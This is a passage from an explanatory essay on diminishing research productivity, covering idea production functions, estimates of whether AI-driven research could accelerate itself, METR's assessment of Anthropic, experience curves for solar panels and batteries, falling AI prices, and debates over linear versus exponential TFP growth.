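so a standard regression can estimate β and λ separately. But A has to grow in every period, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. A and S also tend to rise together, and if the correlation between their logarithms is ρ, the data carry only as much information about each parameter as a sample 1 − ρ² times the size. For American productivity and the number of American researchers, ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth about three.

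The next method, maximum likelihood, adds random shocks to the equation and finds the values of β and λ that make the observed series most probable. It can handle years in which A falls and can allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network. The estimates depend on the kind of shocks the analyst assumes.

For fields with only a few observations, Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian methods, which start from a wide range of plausible parameter values and narrow it with the data. When data are scarce, the range stays wide and depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

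For Stockfish, gains in Elo points can be converted into gains in efficiency by counting about 99 points as a doubling, because a program that runs twice as fast gains about that much. The estimate of r is about 0.8, so doubling research effort makes the program about 1.7 times as efficient. The data for computer vision and several other kinds of software are much thinner. The central estimates there are above 1, but the ranges include values below it.

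These figures depend on the assumption that the measured effort caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

### When AI does the research

Chips have an r of about 5, well above any of these central estimates, but chip progress did not run away because people did the research, and a denser chip does not add more people. AI research could be different. Suppose that AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort S would then be proportional to A, and the idea production function becomes

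growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each advance speeds up the next. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

A modest difference in r has a large effect after a few doublings. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 7.6 months, which is threefold growth a year, the tenth doubling takes about two months with an r of 1.25 and about three years with an r of 0.8. The estimates for software fall on both sides of 1, so it is unclear which path AI research would follow.

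### The feedback threshold

Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption that AI does all the research with a loop that researchers could measure. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually leads, through this loop, to more than another 1 percent, with no growth in staff, chips or data. In symbols:

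r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Here ε_CA is the rise in capability from a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency, and ε_RC is the proportional rise in research effort from a given rise in capability.

They measure capability with the ECI, which rises across models by about 6.5 points each time computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so ε_CA is 6.5. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires ε_RC to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least that much more productive.

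Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain from AI is 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies found no clear gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues put 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the recent models, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

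The threshold is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the threshold for each of the other estimates, assuming effort triples each year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

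With tenfold growth, the estimate of 9 percent would already exceed the threshold. That row probably overstates r, because the tenfold figure is recent and help from AI has probably made effort grow more than threefold a year.

The 9 percent is also likely too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier use of a staff survey because of the survey's sample size, broad questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues still expect the gain per point to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

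### What could weaken the loop

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. First, some parts of training have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Second, the parts AI cannot improve come to make up most of the remaining computation. If AI eliminates nearly all of one half of the computation and leaves the other half unchanged, total efficiency only doubles.

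Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computing power. With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. The pattern in the data could have a milder explanation, though. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing, and if computing power stopped growing they might find methods that suit smaller ones.

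Direct evidence on AI agents doing research so far shows steep diminishing returns. Cunningham and other METR researchers measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. From interviews with contributors, they estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to use up the easy improvements and then fail to find harder ones.

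Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop could speed up progress in only a narrow set of abilities. A computer can check the results of a search for better algorithms, and AI could get much better at tasks of this kind without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, looking for signs of acceleration at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. The team's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

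METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast relies partly on a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and including other companies' models lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4.

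The result depends on where the analyst places the break. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own earlier version of the calculation, which ended with Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break one release later, at Opus 4.6, it rose 4.28-fold, because nearly all of the second line came from one model's jump. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. METR's newer data, which include unreleased models, rule out a jump with no later acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without those models, a single jump would be a plausible reading.

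In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the assessment's key evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

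Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour would have to speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training computing power is growing no faster than before, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy improvements then run out sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing, and Cotra guesses it is now about tenfold. If progress has accelerated only 1.3-fold, which METR also considers possible, the same steps require labour to speed up only about threefold.

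Cotra adds that staff at Anthropic informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models. Taken at face value, that is three times the gain reported in April. At 29 AECI points a year, the score would have risen about 17 points in the seven months between the two reports, so the gain would have grown about 7 percent per point. By this rough measure, the gain per point had not increased.

Progress can double even if the loop is below the threshold. At 9 percent a point, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.6 percent (0.09 × 6.5), which leads to a further 0.36 percent, and so on. The gains total about 2.5 percent, so the loop would eventually multiply algorithmic progress by 2.5 without running away. At 4 percent a point, it would add only about a third. Cotra warns that if the acceleration instead compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.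 METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

### What counts as research effort

Dividing AI research budgets by wages is a poor way to measure research effort, because much of the money buys computing power. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and other work instead of the final training of released models. The price of computing power falls quickly while wages rise, so this method would understate the growth in effort and overstate r.

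Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose that salaries are a third of the budget and staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing power is the other two thirds and grows 3.3-fold. Then

growth of effort = (1/3)·ln(2.5) + (2/3)·ln(3.3) ≈ 1.10

which is threefold growth a year. The weights are guesses, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets. Nor do they publish the computing power behind most new models, which outsiders need to estimate algorithmic efficiency since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for both, and for direct measures of how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

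They also want to know how well labour can replace experiments. If it replaces them poorly, AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. The best test would be to randomly vary how much staff and computing power teams get, but that would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

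AI assistance makes research effort hard to define. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold increase still implies a more than twofold speed-up per researcher if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

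Whether AI's work counts as effort can change whether returns appear to be diminishing. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and human effort both triple each year. Counting only human effort gives an r of 1, which would put AI research on the edge of self-sustaining growth. But if AI also doubles each researcher's productivity every year, total effort grows sixfold annually, and r is ln(3)/ln(6), or about 0.6. Returns would then be clearly diminishing, and the threshold would rise from 15 to 25 percent per ECI point.

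## Solar panels, batteries and falling unit costs

Research effort is hard to count in AI, and for most manufactured goods nobody has tried to count it. Engineers and economists instead record how a product's cost changes as factories make more of it. People who doubt that progress takes ever more input often point to solar panels and batteries, because both have become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage for decades.

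In 1956, enough solar cells to generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost $0.82, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* At the end of 2025 the price was about $0.09, or roughly $0.065 in 2013 dollars, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, an article on the solar industry's yearly technology roadmap. After inflation, the price has fallen nearly 30,000-fold in 70 years.

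Lithium-ion battery packs cost an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). The average was $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). Packs cost 93 percent less in 2025 than in 2010, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, a summary of the same survey. That is an average fall of about 16 percent a year.

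### The experience curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses the name "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that an experience curve follows a power law:

c = c₁·Q^(−w)

The cost of a unit is c = c₁Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative output and c₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−w). With a learning rate of 20 percent, w is about 0.32. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, then cut the cost to 0.8^10, about 11 percent of its starting level.

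PV Tech reports a learning rate of 26 percent for solar modules between 1976 and 2025, up from 24.9 percent two roadmap editions earlier. Ziegler and Trancik estimated in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative market size between 1992 and 2016. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a similar pattern for rockets, with launch costs per kilogram falling 0.34 percent for each 1 percent rise in the cumulative payload sent to space, a learning rate of 21 percent.

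| Product | Learning rate | Exponent (w) | Cost after ten doublings | Rise in cumulative output that halves the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion cells | 20% | 0.32 | 11% | 8.6-fold |
| Space launch | 21% | 0.34 | 9% | 7.7-fold |
| Solar modules | 26% | 0.43 | 5% | 4.9-fold |

If cumulative output grows exponentially, Q = Q₀·e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes

c = c₁·Q₀^(−w) · e^(−w·g·t)

so cost falls exponentially at the rate w·g. Solar capacity grew about 27 percent a year from 2014 to 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*, which makes g 0.24. Multiplying by 0.43 gives a fall in cost of about 10 percent a year, the same average rate that Farmer and Lafond found for the years after 1980.

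So the steady fall in cost also depends on exponentially growing input. The number of panels a dollar buys grows as a power of cumulative output, with an exponent well below 1. According to IEA PVPS (2026), the International Energy Agency's solar programme, cumulative capacity rose from 41 gigawatts in 2010 to almost 3,000 in 2025. At a learning rate of 26 percent, halving the price again would take about 11,700 more gigawatts, nearly four times everything installed so far. Adding that much would take under seven years if cumulative capacity kept growing 27 percent a year, but 17 years if yearly installations stayed at the 2025 level of about 700 gigawatts.

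Growth in the solar market is already slowing. The yearly market grew 93 percent in 2023, about 30 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). PV Tech reports that the trade body SolarPower Europe expects the market to shrink in 2026.

Cumulative output differs from research effort as an input because customers want the panels whether or not making them lowers later costs. If sales volume grows 27 percent a year while the price falls 10 percent, the industry's revenue grows about 14 percent a year. A company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on research would then double its research budget every five years without a subsidy. Nobody in this literature divides the fall in cost by research effort, so the experience curve cannot show whether research productivity in solar has fallen.

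### Prices below cost

Most experience curves use prices because manufacturers keep their costs secret, but prices and costs can diverge for years. *Trends 2025* (IEA PVPS, 2025) blames extreme overcapacity from 2023 onwards for module prices so low that they threatened manufacturers in every region. Between 2013 and 2025, the price fell about 44 percent with each doubling of installed capacity. If it had fallen at the long-run rate of 26 percent, a module would have sold for about $0.22 a watt in 2025, in 2013 dollars, instead of $0.065. Some of that gap probably reflects manufacturers' losses rather than better manufacturing.

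Modules are also only one part of the cost of a solar farm. Modules stayed cheap in 2025, but solar electricity became slightly more expensive, at $44 per megawatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Land, labour and financing do not follow the module's experience curve, and they make up a larger share of the total cost as modules get cheaper.

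Overcapacity pushed down battery prices too. BloombergNEF also credits a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a chemistry that needs no nickel or cobalt. Part of the fall in the average pack price therefore comes from buyers switching to a cheaper product, and that effect ends once everyone who can switch has done so.

### Forecasting tests across technologies

Solar panels and batteries are famous because their costs fell so much, so a fair test needs a wider sample. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas using cost and production data for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative output. A generalised Moore's law has cost fall exponentially with time, regardless of output. Another formula, from the engineer Goddard, ties cost to yearly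 output to capture economies of scale.

Nagy and colleagues tested each formula by hindcasting. They fitted it to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did only slightly worse over short horizons, so scale probably accounts for much of what people call learning. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

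*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found the same small advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond asked how far a simple forecast is likely to be wrong. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount μ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

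τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, and τ²/m from the error in the estimated drift. For a forecast ten years ahead, the two terms are 10 and 20 with five years of data, and 10 and about 3 with 33 years. The formula predicted how quickly errors grew in more than 6,000 hindcasts, once the model allowed good and bad years to cluster. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted. This may be a sign of diminishing returns, but few of the series are long enough to test it.

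Their central forecast for solar modules in 2025 works out to about $0.25 a watt in 2013 dollars, and the actual price was about a quarter of that. Under their formula, a price that low had roughly a 5 percent chance.

The sample favours technologies whose costs fell, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear power. The price of coal has shown no long-run trend for 150 years, and electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. The 53 remaining technologies improved at yearly rates ranging from about 1 percent for carbon black, a filler used in tyres, to more than 50 percent for DNA sequencing.

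### Which way the cause runs

Wright's law and Moore's law have different implications for policy. If panels get cheaper as more are produced, as Wright's law holds, a government can lower the price by subsidising demand. This wouldn't work under Moore's law, where the price falls with time regardless of production, and the subsidy would only pay for more panels.

The data cannot easily separate the two, for a reason that Devendra Sahal worked out in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law with

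w = m/g

whatever the cause of either trend. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one of their technologies, and that the exponents they measured closely matched Sahal's formula.

Lower prices also increase sales, and that alone can produce an experience curve. Suppose that a product's cost falls 10 percent a year because of advances in another industry, and that making more of it does not lower its cost. Buyers purchase 2 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, and demand also grows 5 percent a year for unrelated reasons. Output then grows 25 percent a year, and w is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. An analyst would report a learning rate of 24 percent, nearly the same as solar's, although none of the fall in cost came from learning.

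Separating the explanations requires cases in which output jumps or stalls for reasons unrelated to cost, and the 2013 database had too few of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer later studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft and ships without much regard to price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. If the same split held for solar, Wright's law with a 26 percent learning rate would overstate the effect of extra demand by about a factor of two. However, wartime factories started almost from nothing, so the split may differ in a mature industry.

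### A measure with a ceiling

Cost can keep halving for a long time, because only the price of materials and labour limits how far it can fall. But the efficiency of an ordinary silicon solar cell, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity, cannot exceed about 29.4 percent, because silicon cannot absorb the lowest-energy light and loses part of the energy in higher-energy light.

Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell with an efficiency of 6 percent in 1954. The record for silicon reached 25 percent in 1999 and is now 27.8 percent, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Cumulative solar capacity has doubled about 11 times since 1999, so the record has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point per doubling. Even a perfect silicon cell would generate only 6 percent more power than the record holder.

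More efficient cells reduce costs because they need less area for each watt. But efficiency improved only about fourfold between the 1950s and 2013, while the price fell 2,330-fold. Cheaper silicon and larger factories account for most of the remaining decline. Solar technology therefore looks close to exhausted when measured by efficiency, even though its fall in price is one of the major successes of the past half-century. Engineers can also raise the efficiency limit by changing the cell design. Cells that stack several materials have reached 47.6 percent under concentrated sunlight, though they cost far more to make.

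### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

A similar split appears in AI, where developers pay more each year for the best model while any given level of ability quickly becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. They found the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

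Across the benchmarks, the price of a given level of performance fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye put this at 18 times the pace of lithium batteries. That ratio compares continuous rates, and dividing ln(13), or 2.56, by 18 gives a fall of about 13 percent a year for batteries. The price drops fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent a quarter, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

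Estimates of the decline depend on what the analyst holds fixed. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available that month. They regressed the logarithm of this cost on the model's score and the date, keeping only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer, so the total cost falls more slowly than the price per token.

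*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the price per token at constant capability across the whole market, including models that were never the best value.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall in price per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Score on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 7- to 19-fold across benchmarks |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on GPQA Diamond | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
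| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on AIME (mathematics) | April 2024 – November 2025 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on SWE-bench Verified (software) | April 2024 – November 2025 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, price per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 1.1 to 2.4 |

Zhu found that nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at about the old price, since companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but that test used token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 that covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so the result does not contradict the 13-fold estimate. Prices fall at close to Epoch AI's rate for a buyer who always switches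 to the cheapest adequate model, and much more slowly for one who pays typical prices.

Part of the decline could come from shrinking profit margins or from investors covering AI companies' losses, much as solar manufacturers' losses have lowered module prices. To limit these effects, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition keeps their price near the cost of computing. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. That estimate uses only the best-value models. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA score did not fall.

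### Cheaper answers and rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends follow from one formula. Suppose that reaching capability I at time t costs

cost = k · e^(b·I − m·t)

At a fixed capability I, cost falls at the rate m. But if the leading models gain v units of capability a year, the cost of using the leader changes at the rate b·v − m, so it rises when b·v exceeds m. In their example, the price of computing falls tenfold while a 1 percent better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

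Their two ranges also give a rough idea of how steeply returns diminish at the frontier. If a fixed score gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year and the best score gets 3 to 18 times more expensive, reaching next year's best score with this year's models and prices would cost 15 to 180 times as much as reaching this year's. Developers' spending on computing, which rises several-fold a year, is not directly comparable because it covers training as well as answering.

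On GPQA Diamond, performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, and models below a set budget had stopped improving by late 2025. The budget mattered much less in mathematics, where a model that cost 10 cents to run on AIME could match what a one-dollar model had achieved about three months earlier.

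## Productivity growth in the whole economy

An economy can keep growing even if each of its technologies runs into limits, as long as people keep inventing new ones. Steam power gave way to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and semiconductors came later. Guzey and colleagues point out that a century or two earlier, the chip study would have had to examine gears, relays or vacuum tubes. Progress in those devices would have revealed little about the growth that transistors later brought.

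Bloom and colleagues consider the extreme case of this possibility, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from new ones. Romer's model works this way, with A standing for the number of products. Research productivity within each product line would be zero, yet a constant number of researchers could still produce constant percentage growth. Testing this version requires data for the whole economy.

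### Research effort and productivity since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues measured research output as the average growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. The figures for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon, and the later ones from official statistics on private business. The researchers measured research input as American investment in "intellectual property products", a category in the national accounts that consists mainly of R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. As in their other cases, they divided this spending by the wage of skilled workers.

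US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the period 2000–2014, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. In the published paper, Bloom and colleagues describe this as a halving every 13 years, so the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Effort doubled about every 16 years, and growth slowed.

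Research productivity fell 4.7-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s, halving about every nine years. It fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, and at that rate halving would have taken more than 25 years. It rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research effort grew.

The input series includes software, but businesses bought almost none before the 1960s, so it exaggerates the growth of research. If half of the recent total were not research, effort would have risen about 12-fold instead of 23-fold, and research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold. The series also leaves out foreign research, although American firms use ideas from it. Bloom and colleagues accept that their data could be better on such points but think that no reasonable change would reverse the result.

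The national figures and the case studies each rule out a possibility that the other leaves open. A growing number of products could explain the national decline in research productivity, but not the declines in corn and chips. New products could offset the declines in corn and chips, but then national research productivity would be constant, and it is not.

### Listed firms, Germany, China and Japan

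Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on American stock markets, because their case studies might not be typical. They used growth in a firm's sales, or another measure of its size, as its output of ideas and compared this growth with the firm's research effort from one decade to the next. They kept only firms whose output had grown, because a firm cannot produce a negative number of ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms, by about 10 percent a year on average, so it halved about every seven years.

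The firm-level data are weaker evidence than the case studies, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. A firm's sales can grow for reasons other than research, such as buying a competitor or advertising well. Firms also tend to join the stock market while growing fast and then slow down as they mature, even as their research budgets keep rising. Comparing a firm's early years with its later ones would show falling research productivity even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

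Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to firms in Germany and China in 2020 and, as Nintil notes, found the same decline. In 2019, Miyagawa and Ishikawa reported a decline in Japanese industry. These results make it unlikely that the pattern is limited to the United States, but they have the same problem with maturing firms. The Chinese results have a further problem, because firms there could grow quickly at first by adopting foreign technology, and that source of growth shrinks as they catch up.

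### Growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that American TFP never grew exponentially, so the fall in its growth rate is not the slowdown economists usually describe. If TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was about 2.5 percent a year at first. After 40 years TFP had doubled, so the same yearly gain was about 1.2 percent, and after 60 years it was 1 percent.

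To test whether productivity grows linearly or exponentially, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American total factor productivity from 1947 to 1983. Both fitted well. When he extended them to 2019, the straight line stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential curve ended far above them.

In a longer test, he used TFP data that Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat compiled for 23 countries since 1890. For each year, he estimated the recent trend using only earlier data and projected it forward, assuming growth by either a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. The table gives the typical forecast error as a percentage of average TFP.

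| Countries and period | Years ahead | Error with constant amounts | Error with constant percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

Forecasts that assumed constant yearly gains were better in all 23 countries. However, Philippon finds that the yearly gain in the United States jumped around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. British income figures suggest earlier jumps in the late 1600s and around 1830. Growth was roughly linear between these jumps, but the jumps make the record over several centuries look more like an exponential.

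Unlike TFP, income per person rises by a growing amount each year, because higher productivity leads firms to invest in more equipment, which raises output further. The percentage growth of income per person still falls towards zero in the long run.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises the main criticism, which is that in a fair comparison exponential curves fit better over longer periods, and the straight line fits recent data better mainly because of how the test treats random errors. American TFP swung by similar amounts from year to year before and after the Second World War, so the swings shrank as a percentage of TFP. A test that assumes constant percentage swings can count this against the exponential model even if the model's trend is right.

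The follow-up paper *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) addresses part of the criticism with a Bayesian test. (Callum Jones, the co-author here, is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) The test starts with a 90 percent probability that the exponential model is better and updates that probability as each forecast can be checked against the data. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to 100 percent. The result held when the test allowed the size of the random swings to change between periods. In a simpler comparison that ignored the swings, the additive model's average squared error was less than half the exponential model's.

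Data up to 1960 could not settle whether productivity grows linearly or exponentially. Robert Solow's 1957 study of American productivity used figures for 1909 to 1949, and Jones and colleagues show that those figures favour neither model. China's record is also ambiguous, because its growth sped up sharply around 1980. Jones and colleagues concede that a curve with a gentler bend than an exponential might fit as well as a straight line.

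If TFP growth has been additive, with a roughly constant yearly gain since the 1930s, then research productivity, the gain per unit of research effort, fell about 23-fold instead of 41-fold, because effort rose 23-fold. Effort doubled every 16 years, and in 16 years TFP rose by about 0.4 on Philippon's scale. American productivity, like corn yields, has therefore grown roughly linearly while research effort grew exponentially.

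Jones and colleagues take their result to mean that φ is close to zero, which is the same as a β of 1. But in that case the yearly gain in TFP is proportional to research effort, so the gain should have risen 23-fold, as research effort did. They acknowledge that the additive model does not solve the research productivity puzzle. Philippon mentions one possible solution, treating TFP as the logarithm of the stock of knowledge. Exponentially growing research then makes the stock of knowledge grow exponentially, and TFP rises by a steady amount each year.

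### TFP as a measure of innovation

Guzey and colleagues object to the aggregate test because they consider TFP a terrible measure of innovation. TFP covers everything that labour and capital do not explain, so it can change when nobody has invented anything.

Output per worker can rise when people move into jobs that suit them better. Philippon cites an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues that 20 to 40 percent of the growth in American labour productivity over about 60 years came from better use of talent, as women and black men entered professions that had been largely closed to them. Bloom and colleagues ask how much of TFP growth comes from such changes rather than from innovation.

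Whether TFP has slowed also depends partly on whether schooling counts as technical progress. One of Philippon's two American series, by the economist John Fernald, normally removes the effect of a better-educated workforce from TFP, while the other leaves it in. With that effect removed, TFP grows slightly more slowly than a straight line.

Differences between countries are the clearest sign that TFP measures more than invention. In units of American TFP in 1947, the yearly TFP gain in the euro area fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, while the American gain rose from 0.023 to 0.027. European firms could buy most of the same computers and read the same scientific journals, so a shortage of new ideas is unlikely to explain the difference in trends.

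This criticism is a good reason not to treat TFP growth as a count of ideas, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that growth has required more and more research. For mismeasured TFP to explain the whole decline, actual growth since 2000 would have to be 41 times the measured rate, or roughly 40 percent a year.

### Counting patents instead

The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster, either because its engine is wearing out or because it is going uphill. Similarly, growth per unit of research may fall because each researcher produces fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to output, and data on research spending and growth cannot distinguish the two. The essay accepts that growth per unit of research has fallen and disputes only the cause proposed by Bloom and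 colleagues.

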